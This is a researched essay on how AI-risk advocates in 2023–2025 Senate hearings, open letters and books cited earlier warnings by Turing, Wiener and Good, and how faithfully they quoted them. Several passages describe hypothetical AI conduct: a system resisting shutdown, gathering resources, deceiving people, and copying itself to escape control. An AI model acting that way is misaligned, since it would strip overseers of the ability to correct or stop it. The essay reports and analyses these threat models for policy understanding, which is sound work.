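# The "experts warned for decades" argument in AI policy testimony, open letters and books, 2023–2025

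## What is the "experts warned for decades" argument, and where was it made?

On 25 July 2023 Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told a US Senate subcommittee that the mathematician Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would one day take control. "We have pretty much completely ignored this warning," he said, according to *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of the hearing. He compared this to aliens emailing to announce their arrival and getting an automatic reply that humanity was out of the office, and said that humanity had now come back and read the email.

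In its general form, the "experts warned for decades" argument is that knowledgeable people long ago foresaw grave danger from artificial intelligence (AI), that the rest of the world ignored them, and that governments should therefore act now. Many people made this argument between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months it had brought AI to general notice. Politicians who had never considered the subject wanted to know how seriously to take talk of human extinction, and seventy years of warnings seemed to be part of the answer.

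### Three claims and a conclusion

Speakers usually delivered the argument as a single thought. It contains separate claims, though, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A priority claim is an assertion that a person or group raised a concern early, or before others, and a dated document is enough to settle it. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, made one when he told senators that his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dates from 2000 and had worked for over a decade on aligning AI systems with what people want.

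A foresight claim is the stronger claim that events have since proved the early voices right. At the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the psychologist Gary Marcus as a critic who had anticipated many of AI's current limitations "decades in advance", according to a rush transcript (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). On this account, Marcus foresaw what AI would fail to do, not how dangerous it would become. Testing any foresight claim requires checking the person's whole track record, including wrong predictions, and guarding against hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was.

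An authority claim is the claim that a concern deserves weight because eminent people hold it. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) began "Top AI Scientists Warn", and the signatories listed below it included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and "the top two most cited computer scientists". This claim needs evidence that eminence in building AI carries over to forecasting its effects, and that equally eminent people do not disagree. Some did disagree, and IT Brew (2023) pointed out that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta, had not signed.

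From these claims speakers drew the conclusion that lawmakers should act now. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, the written version of his testimony, ran everything together within a few paragraphs. He called Turing "the founder of computer science", dated the warning to 1951, told the story of the aliens, and added that all three witnesses had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Then he announced "a window of opportunity to assert human control over AI technology". (On paper the warning had been "largely ignored", which is milder than what he said aloud.)

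The foresight claim is the weakest part of that passage. The joke about the email assumes that the ship is on its way, and in July 2023 no machine had taken control in Turing's sense. Russell did offer evidence that researchers expected human-level AI sooner than before. That evidence bears on how soon the danger might come, but it doesn't show whether Turing was right about what would happen then.

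In the same testimony, Russell also described an eminent scientist's mistaken prediction. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed hopes of power from the atom as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilárd read about the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that it is better to prepare now and find there was time to spare than to prepare too late. This is arguably a stronger reason for acting early than the appeal to Turing, because it does not depend on anyone having predicted the future correctly.

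### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Russell used a stricter definition, which required this in "every relevant dimension" of human ability, and told the senators that AGI had always been the field's stated goal. He did not think that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had reached it, but he called them a piece of the puzzle.

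Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, though some definitions are less demanding. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, defined it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Russell explained the difficulty with the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. An AI system with a fixed and badly specified objective will likewise pursue it as written. He also gave the example of social media, where companies trained algorithms to maximise clicks and the algorithms learned to do so by manipulating users and polarising societies. He thought language models were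 a worse case, because they learn by imitating human text and nobody can tell which human goals they have absorbed.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bad alignment can lead to it. Russell argued that a capable enough system may block interference, gather resources and deceive people whatever its objective, because being switched off would prevent it from reaching that objective, while money, computers and human ignorance of its plans would all help.

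Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. To explain how loss of control could lead to extinction, Bourgon compared people with other species. Humans have driven many animals to extinction without hating them, because human goals conflicted with the animals' interests, and he expected machines that outclass people to pose the same threat. He thought extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, but conceded that the systems of 2023 posed no such threat. His argument doesn't require machines to be conscious. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, a later submission to the Senate, blamed films such as *Terminator* for the idea that consciousness is the worry. He wrote that the problem is competence, as it is for a chess player who loses to a better program.

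Two groups recur in the debate. AI risk advocates argue in public for action against catastrophic or extinction-level harm from advanced AI. AI ethics researchers mainly study harm from systems already in use, such as bias, surveillance and labour exploitation. The groups differ in their main subject, but their concerns often overlap. Russell's written testimony covered bias, manipulation, disinformation and jobs before it turned to the control of AI. At the July hearing, Senator Josh Hawley raised a newspaper report about contractors in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT, at average rates that he gave as $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. The first footnote of the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper by AI ethics researchers, next to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book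 about extinction risk. AI ethics researchers also claim to have warned first, which competes with the AI risk advocates' own claim.

### The main documents, 2023–2025

The argument, or parts of it, came up around a handful of letters, hearings and books. One occasion was a Senate "AI Insight Forum", part of a series of expert discussions for senators. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, introduced it as a session on long-term risks and "preventing doomsday scenarios". The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists fifteen participants besides the senators.

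| Date | Document or event | Who spoke | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, from the Future of Life Institute | AI researchers and technologists, including Elon Musk | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model; failing that, a government moratorium |
| 16 May 2023 | Senate subcommittee hearing | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) | Altman: licences and tests for models above a threshold of capability. Montgomery: rules for risky uses of AI, with the technology itself left alone |
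| 30 May 2023 | One-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others | That reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
| 25 July 2023 | Senate subcommittee hearing | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Bengio, Russell | Amodei: safety tests before release and a secure chip supply. Bengio: licences and far more safety research. Russell: a regulatory agency and forced recall of systems that break the rules |
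| 6 December 2023 | Senate AI Insight Forum on "doomsday scenarios" | Bengio, Russell, Bourgon, Andrew Ng and others | Russell: developers must prove safety before release. Bourgon: an international coalition that forgoes smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree it is safe |
| September 2025 | Book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI | An international halt to work on superintelligence |
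| 22 October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence, from the Future of Life Institute | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and others | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |

The requests range from no particular policy to a worldwide ban. Altman, Amodei and Russell all signed the sentence on extinction, but they asked the Senate for rather different things at two hearings, one held before its release and one after. Old warnings, even sound ones, are therefore little help in choosing which law to pass, and a call to "act now" needs other arguments to establish what the action should be.

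Demands hardened over time. A signatory of the 2025 statement, writing in Asia Times, stressed that its demand was not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. The number of signatories also grew. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on the pause letter a week after its date, and the Future of Life Institute has since put the total at 31,810. The 2025 statement had more than 700 signatories at its launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the institute later counted 134,015. The institute's website dates the statement 22 September 2025, but AFP and Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) both reported it on 22 October.

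By then, writers had started to treat the 2023 documents as earlier warnings. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* presented the new statement as building on previous open letters, including the Center's own.

### Science fiction, panic or marketing?

In 2023, AI risk advocates faced suspicion that the fear came from films, was a sudden panic, or was a way for companies to attract business.

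Blumenthal raised the first suspicion, that the danger is science fiction, when he opened the hearing of 25 July. However much he spoke of AI's benefits, he said, what gripped the people he met was "the science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control". He answered by pointing to his witnesses, "experts who know firsthand the potential for harm", and said a little later that "the future is not science fiction or fantasy". Russell used Turing's authority for the same purpose, since Turing, a computing pioneer, had described the scenario 33 years before *The Terminator* reached cinemas. But that date is weaker evidence than it seems, because Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* had already shown artificial workers wiping out humanity. The suspicion also came up again later that afternoon, when Blumenthal himself said that an AI model spreading like a virus "seems a bit like science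 fiction".

The timing of the warnings lent support to the suspicion of panic. Hawley remarked on 16 May that the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". Senator Dick Durbin reminded colleagues that the Senate exists to slow things down and not to react to public sentiment. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported that experts had come together "again" to voice alarm, two months after the pause letter. When Schumer opened the December forum, he said the goal was "not to cause panic", and he told reporters afterwards that the panellists had taken a calmer approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*.

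Citing an old warning is a natural reply to the charge of panic. It was also convenient, because some of the most eminent witnesses had changed their minds only recently. Bengio told the senators that the leap made by systems like ChatGPT had surprised him, and that he and other leading researchers now thought human-level AI might be years or decades away, rather than the decades or even centuries they had once expected. Russell quoted Hinton saying something similar. Turing's lecture gave the warning a long history, which Bengio's and Hinton's own statements about timing could not. The Center for AI Safety explained the sudden rise in warnings differently. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the center wrote in the preamble to its statement that people can find it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. That may well be true, but it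 fits poorly with the claim that experts had been warning all along.

The extinction statement drew suspicion that it was marketing. IT Brew compared it to a "who's who" of leaders building the technology they warned about, and the web address of the Los Angeles Times report contains the words "is it a marketing ploy". Hawley asked Amodei about money directly, and Amodei agreed that Google had invested about $300 million in Anthropic for at least a tenth of the company. Turing's 1951 warning is a good answer to this suspicion because he had no AI product to sell. The academics who signed the statement were a partial answer too. Yet the Center for AI Safety listed "CEOs of top AI labs" first among its notable signatories, so the names that gave the statement authority also invited suspicion. The press release for the 2025 statement named no head of a leading AI company among its signatories.

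AI risk advocates also pointed to the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb as a precedent for insiders sounding the alarm. The issue of the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* that announced the pause letter (Akhil, 2023) also carried an item on why the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, two 1945 appeals by scientists on the bomb project, were relevant again. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the bomb existed. Schumer had apparently tired of the comparison by December, when he asked the forum's participants for new metaphors and said that AI, in most of its applications, was not as inherently dangerous as nuclear power.

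## What did Turing, Wiener and Good write, and how were they quoted in 2023–2025?

The Alan Turing talk behind Russell's remark about an ignored warning is five printed pages long, and Turing describes machines taking control only in the last sentence. AI risk advocates also quote Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, and in 1960 he wrote about machines that outrun their operators. Good, a statistician who had worked beside Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described in 1965 how one very intelligent machine might go on to design better ones. All three thought that people could lose control of machines, but they differed over how soon this might happen and whether anyone should hold back from building such machines. Short quotations tend to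 hide those differences.

### Turing's talk of 1951

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) questioned the saying "You cannot make a machine to think for you", which he thought most people accepted without argument. He granted that ordinary machinery bears the saying out, since it repeats one job. But logicians know that a machine could in theory check a formal proof. By Gödel's theorem, any such machine will fail to answer some questions that a mathematician could settle. Turing replied that the mathematician's ability comes with a tendency to make mistakes. He argued that someone who occasionally finds an entirely new method is bound to go wrong at other times, and that very reliable people seldom find new methods.

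Turing concluded that a machine could imitate the human mind closely, errors included, if it learned from experience. An engineer would build a fairly simple machine and hand it to a schoolmaster, who would teach it English and games such as chess and Go without knowing how it worked. Turing wanted to rule out cheating, because someone who knew the design could choose lessons that forced the machine into a structure planned beforehand. He thought that was almost as bad as putting a man inside it. The machine would record everything it had said, heard and played, look up how similar choices had turned out, and choose accordingly. The schoolmaster would have two keys, one standing for pleasure and the other for pain, and a tape of random digits would stop experience from completely determining the machine's behaviour.

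Turing's two keys are recognisably the same idea as reinforcement learning, which Russell defined for the senators in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* as learning from positive and negative rewards. He listed a form of it among the steps in ChatGPT's training.

Turing turned to consequences only at the end, when he asked his listeners to assume "for the sake of argument" that such machines were a genuine possibility. He expected great opposition, some of it from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it probably "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control,"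 he concluded, in the way Samuel Butler described in his novel *Erewhon*.

The phrase about feeble powers is part of a joke that intellectuals need not fear unemployment, because keeping up with the machines will be a full-time job. The text exists in more than one version. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article about Turing and his intelligent machine, reproduces one in which the joke is sharper, with the intellectuals busy "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". Turing probably meant the joke to make a serious point, but he gave very little argument for the last step. He explained why machines would become cleverer than people, but not why cleverer machines would end up in charge or want to be. Russell had to supply that part himself, arguing that a capable system will resist interference whatever its objective.

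Quotations of the passage leave out most of this context. Russell joined its two best-known clauses with an ellipsis, omitting the sentence about machines that do not die and that converse with each other. His quotation therefore keeps Turing's word "therefore" but only half of the reasoning it refers to. It also starts after the words "for the sake of argument" and stops at "control", before the reference to *Erewhon*.

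The lost reference to *Erewhon* matters because it shows that the idea was almost eighty years old when Turing repeated it. Samuel Butler published the novel in 1872, and its chapters called "The Book of the Machines" contain a treatise arguing that machines are evolving and will come to dominate people. The Erewhonians are persuaded and destroy most of their machinery. Butler was a satirist who also argued the other way, treating machines as extensions of the human body in an 1865 newspaper letter. At the July hearing, citing Turing helped to show that the fear was more than science fiction, yet Turing himself had referred his audience to a novel. That doesn't make him wrong, but strictly speaking, a Victorian novelist gave the warning before any AI expert did.

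It is also unclear whether Turing was warning anyone in this talk, since he did not call the outcome bad or propose any response to it. He came closer in another 1951 talk, the BBC broadcast "Can Digital Computers Think?", where he described the danger of machines superseding us as "remote but not astronomically remote" and said it could reasonably cause anxiety. The broadcast supports the word "warned" better than the passage Russell chose, but it is poor support for urgency, because Turing added that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

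Humanity is also accused of ignoring Turing. Some people did hear his 1951 talk, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, but hardly anyone could read it in his lifetime. The catalogue of the Turing archive at King's College, Cambridge, describes it as a lecture to the "'51 Society" at Manchester. An annotator of one online copy identifies the society as a BBC radio programme and adds that the mathematicians Max Newman and Peter Hilton and the philosopher Michael Polanyi discussed the talk afterwards. Turing died in 1954. His mother included the talk in her memoir of him, according to an online bibliography, *A full listing of Turing's papers*. The copyright notice in the memoir's 2012 centenary edition, Sara Turing's *Alan M. Turing*, dates the memoir to 1959. *Philosophia Mathematica* printed the talk in 1996, in a new series for documents "otherwise not readily available".

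"Ignored" is therefore half right. The journal's summary of the talk mentions the random element, the analogue of pleasure and the prospect of machines more intelligent than humans, but not the machines taking control. Even attentive readers seem not to have thought the last sentence was the point. However, Russell's email from the aliens implies that the people responsible received a message and declined to act on it. Turing gave his warning on a discussion programme, and for decades it sat in a memoir and an archive.

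### Wiener's article of 1960

Wiener was already complaining about ignored warnings sixty-three years before Russell's testimony. Wiener (1960) adapted *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, from a lecture he had given to a scientific meeting in Chicago the previous December. Many people, he wrote, had "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques" and flatly contradicted Butler's early prediction that machines might take control of mankind. He blamed a common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. People who believe this also tend to believe that they can always intervene to change what the machine is doing.

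Wiener's first objection was that a machine can escape its operators without being more intelligent than they are, because it may work so fast that it finishes the job before they understand what it is doing. He compared this to a driver who reacts so slowly that the car hits the wall before he can stop it. He conceded that people can probably, in principle, understand any machine they make eventually. But he warned that this might take years or even generations, and that criticism is useless after the event.

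Wiener next discussed machines that learn, using the real example of checkers (draughts) programs that IBM researchers had developed. The simplest program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as the value of the pieces and their mobility, with a fixed weight for each factor. A learning program also stops between games to work out which weights would have best fitted the wins in its past games, then plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, such a program could clearly beat the person who had written it. He concluded that these machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This is a modest claim, since the programmer could still switch the machine off, and the machine was still clumsy at finishing a game it had nearly won.

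Wiener thought that a fast machine that learns is dangerous when it has the wrong goal. He imagined one that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win by those rules at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener also described a factory owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he can't sell all the bottles. He saw the same danger in stories about magic, such as W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

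In the article's best-known sentence, Wiener urges his readers to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He limits this advice to machines with which we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started them, because they act too fast and too irrevocably. Quoted without that condition, it becomes general advice about choosing goals carefully. The full sentence suggests two kinds of precaution, getting the purpose right or keeping the ability to interfere. Russell asked the Senate for something of the second kind in July 2023, when he proposed a kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers.

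Quoting that sentence alone also omits Wiener's caution about what machines could do. He thought the human brain was far more efficient than any machine at the higher levels of logic, and expected that "for a long time at least" there would be some level at which the brain was better. He saw intelligence and obedience as conflicting aims, and illustrated this with the clever Greek slave who ends up dominating his Roman master. So he took Butler's catastrophe seriously and thought it came nearer as machines improved, but he didn't ask for a law or a pause. He ended by criticising the "naive assumption" that the faster we employ new powers the better, and by urging scientists to imagine where those powers might lead.

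Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer known for his checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* later in 1960 with a short article titled as a refutation. He denied that machines could have originality or threaten mankind. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from occasional malfunctions, produces nothing that people have not put into it. He allowed that programs might one day rewrite their own rules or design better machines, but only after someone had told them how.

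Samuel seems to have been right that his program had no will of its own, but it is less clear that this answers Wiener. Wiener's bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner by following its instructions exactly. The question that matters now is whether a system can do serious harm while doing only what its instructions and training lead it to do, and on that question Wiener had the stronger argument. But the exchange is awkward for anyone who appeals to authority, because Samuel knew more than anyone else about the program Wiener was using as evidence, and he rejected the alarm in print within months. In his written testimony, Russell praised Samuel's program as the ancestor of AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the world's best Go player, but did not mention that Samuel thought such fears were mistaken.

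### Good's paper of 1965

Good (1966) opens *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." (The volume has a 1965 copyright, and most people cite that year.) Good was urging construction, not calling for a halt. According to the paper's contents list, the introduction and the section on the value of ultraintelligent machines take up about six pages, and a theory of how brains handle meaning and memory takes up about forty.

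In the paragraph that made the paper famous, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

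Good also thought the step from ordinary intelligence to ultraintelligence would be short. B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer, had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since making a human brain in the usual way is easier. Good answered that if somebody could build such a machine, spending twice as much would probably produce an ultraintelligent one.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His definition implies that the machine could design something better than itself, or at least better than people could design. An explosion also requires that each improvement make the next one easier, or at least not much harder, and that the work not stall for lack of materials, experiments or money. Good might be right that these conditions would hold, but that is a claim about how research works, and it doesn't follow from the definition.

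In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book about the dangers of AI, Barrat observed that writers constantly quote Good's paragraph but almost always leave out the paper's opening sentence and the condition about docility. The quotation site organism.earth, for example, drops the condition in *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* by putting a full stop after "ever make". Readers who don't see the opening sentence may suppose that Good was urging people to hold back, and those who don't see the condition may suppose that he had not noticed the problem of control.

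In a 1959 report on perceptrons, an early type of artificial neural network, Good had already written that the intelligence explosion might lead to a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings, which researchers now call alignment. As Barrat recounts, Good predicted in 1962 that intelligent machines would need to offer political and economic advice to make up for problems they had created, including unemployment and the overpopulation that would follow once they had helped to eliminate disease. By 1965 he expected people to fear and respect the machines, "and perhaps even" love them.

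According to Barrat, Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built quickly because he had seen computing machines help to win one war, was living under the threat of another, and thought humanity faced problems too complicated to solve without help. This is a guess about Good's motives, though a plausible one. The first sentence of his paper makes far more sense as a judgement about comparative risks than as simple enthusiasm.

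Good later seems to have changed his mind. In a short autobiography, written in the third person in 1998 to accept an award from the IEEE Computer Society, he recalled the opening sentence of his paper and said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He wrote that international competition meant people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings. Nobody read the text aloud at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant for many years, gave Barrat a copy after Good's death.

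Barrat quotes the document at length, and there is no reason to doubt it. But the quotation is a single passage from a playful piece of writing, Good uses the word "suspects", and it reaches us through an author who shares the conclusion. Good said he changed his view because he had lost faith that rival countries would hold back, and he does not appear to have discovered a new technical danger. His reason is a claim about politics, on which a statistician has no special authority.

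### The dates they gave

Advocates seldom quote what Turing, Wiener and Good predicted about timing, which is the easiest part of their record to check. The table lists their own forecasts on timing and one that Wiener passed on from others.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: a computer will play the imitation game so well that an average questioner has no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes | About 2000 | Late, probably by two decades or more |
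| Turing, 1951: if machines supersede people at all, it will almost certainly be within a thousand years | About 2950 | Open |
| Wiener, 1960, reporting friends' views: a machine will play chess at master level in 10 to 25 years | 1970–1985 | Right: Belle, built at Bell Laboratories, earned a master's rating in 1983 |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not in the twentieth century | 2000 | Wrong |

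In the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. No machine available in 2000 could pass for a person under open questioning as well as Turing had predicted for about that time. In July 2023, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Bengio told senators that with systems like ChatGPT it was becoming difficult to tell whether one was dealing with a human or a machine. That is an impression, not a test result, but it suggests that Turing's prediction came true about twenty years late.

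Good's prediction was further off. He said "more probable than not", so one failure doesn't prove that he reasoned badly. But he was predicting a machine that surpasses the cleverest people at everything, and nobody had one when Russell testified, more than two decades after Good's deadline. Wiener did better because he was more careful. He passed on his friends' estimate for chess but declined to make his own, saying he was no chess expert.

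Good's guess about the method was much better than his guess about the date. He believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", according to the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) in Virginia Tech's online repository. Many AI researchers would have disagreed for decades afterwards, but the language models of 2023 are neural networks with billions of adjustable parameters. Such networks may or may not become ultraintelligent, but they have come closer than any other design. Good also expected his own theory of brain cells and meaning to explain part of the machine's behaviour. That prediction has fared less well, at least judging by Russell's statement to the Senate that the internal workings of these systems remain a mystery.

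The three men were therefore better at seeing how machines might become intelligent than at saying when. Quoting only Turing on rewards and Good on neural networks would make them look like prophets, while quoting only Good on the year 2000 would make them look foolish. Either selection invites hindsight bias. The errors over timing matter most for the policy debate, because advocates in 2023 were telling politicians that time was short. Their writings give that claim almost no support, since Turing's thousand years allow any amount of delay and Good's deadline had already passed.

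### What became of the quotations

Russell used Turing's sentence in three versions during 2023, and Turing's position changed a little each time. In his written testimony in July, Russell first asked how people can keep power for ever over entities more powerful than themselves. He then said that Turing had "answered this question" in 1951, and quoted him with the ellipsis. A footnote identified the lecture and cited the typescript. The aliens' email came next. In it the aliens said they would arrive in fifty years, a detail Russell left out when he spoke. Fifty years from 1951 is 2001, more than twenty years before the testimony. Russell may have been thinking of Turing's forecast for the imitation game, or may just have wanted a round number.

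When he spoke to the subcommittee, Russell paraphrased Turing as having "warned" that machines would take control once AI "outstrips our feeble powers". The paraphrase keeps Turing's conditional form, but it omits his hedge "it seems probable" and does not mention that he was supposing such machines for the sake of argument.

Senator Blumenthal took up the story right after the opening statements. He retold Russell's anecdote about Lord Rutherford, then said that "we have to be back in the office to answer that email", which he called "a siren blaring for everyone to hear". The message, he said, was that AI is here and that people should beware of what it will do if nobody controls it. Within an afternoon, a supposition about machines that did not yet exist had become an alarm about existing ones. Blumenthal did not mention Turing or quote anyone, and he may well have been right about the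 urgency. But that urgency came from the witnesses, who had talked about the next few years, and could not have come from Turing's 1951 remarks.

In his statement for the Senate forum that December, Russell quoted the same words with the same ellipsis. He no longer mentioned aliens or complained that humanity had ignored the warning. He wrote that Turing "viewed the problem as insoluble", referring to the problem of how to keep power over more powerful entities.

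This is the least accurate of the three versions. In the Manchester talk Turing said what he expected to happen if matters took their course, and never asked whether people could find a way to stay in control. He described some methods of control, but only for a machine still in training. The schoolmaster had two keys, the mechanic could return a faulty machine to an earlier state, and an experimenter who secretly fixed some of the supposedly random choices could "control the development of the machine to some extent". In the BBC broadcast he allowed that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought we should still feel humbled. "Insoluble" is a much stronger claim than the pessimism one can reasonably read into the closing sentence of the talk.

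In using the word, Russell was also citing Turing's authority for a view that he does not hold himself. In both statements he wrote of making AI systems provably safe and beneficial, and in July he predicted that researchers would eventually manage it. In December he asked that developers prove their systems safe before release. If the problem had no solution, no developer of a sufficiently powerful system could ever do that, and the honest proposal would be a permanent ban.

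None of these versions misquotes Turing or reverses his meaning. They show that a founder of computer science said in 1951 that intelligent machines would probably overtake people and then take control, which is enough to answer anyone who thinks the worry began with ChatGPT or Hollywood. The quotation is not useful beyond that, because Turing offered no evidence about language models, gave no date that would make the matter pressing in 2023, and asked for no policy.

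Wiener would have served Russell's purpose better than Turing. The central technical worry in both of Russell's written statements is the King Midas problem, in which a machine is given a badly specified goal. Wiener had set it out at length in 1960, with a mechanism, a worked example about nuclear war and a real machine that had already surprised its maker. Neither statement mentions him or Good. The obvious explanation is that every senator has probably heard of Turing, and very few will have heard of the other two. But Wiener's argument doesn't depend on his reputation, since anyone can check whether a machine with a badly chosen goal behaves as he described.

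Good has been quoted more prominently outside Congress. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, opened the chapter on the intelligence explosion in his widely read 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* with Good's famous paragraph. He ended the quotation at "the last invention that man need ever make", before the condition about docility. A later chapter discusses at length the difficulty of controlling systems more intelligent than their makers, so the cut was not a sign of indifference to the problem. Aschenbrenner also argued that the United States must reach superintelligence before China does. The opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper, in which he tied human survival to building an ultraintelligent machine early, would have supported that argument, but his later remark about international competition and lemmings would have counted against it.

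## How were AI company leaders' earlier warnings quoted back to them in Congress?

On 16 May 2023, Senator Blumenthal read a sentence to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, from a warning Altman had published eight years earlier. Unlike Turing, Wiener and Good, Altman could be asked what he had meant. Blumenthal then suggested a meaning that the rest of the text does not support.

### The exchange of 16 May 2023

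According to Hendrix's transcript, Blumenthal told Altman that Altman had once called building superhuman machines "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He gave no source or date, and added that Altman "may have had in mind" the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. He then asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

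Altman answered only the second question, about jobs. He expected AI to have a significant effect on them, though he thought the effect was very hard to predict. He called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature", and said it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. He expected it to automate some jobs away and create others that he believed would be much better. He did not correct the senator's interpretation or mention anyone dying.

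After giving his own view on jobs, Gary Marcus, the psychologist testifying beside Altman, said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. He added that Altman had never said what it was, and that it was "germane to find out". Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fears were that the field, the technology and the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said.

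That reply is much vaguer than the sentence Blumenthal had quoted. It could cover anything from rigged elections to human extinction, and Blumenthal did not ask which. Near the end of the hearing, Senator Hawley listed lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections as possible harms, and asked whether he had missed anything. No witness added extinction.

Altman did discuss safeguards against catastrophe when Senator John Kennedy raised the subject. Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they assumed that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits, and tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. But he didn't tell the senators that he had once called the technology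 humanity's greatest threat and meant it literally.

### The posts of 2015

Altman wrote the sentence in the first of two blog posts in early 2015, when he was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and advises start-ups. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (6 March 2015) dates the second post to that week. OpenAI was announced that December.

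In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman ranked threats by how completely they could destroy humanity. He thought some others, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate, were more certain to happen, but he doubted that any of them would kill every human, as a superhuman machine could. He added that people already feared most of these other threats. A senator who hears only the sentence calling AI the "greatest" threat will probably take it to mean that AI is the thing most likely to kill us.

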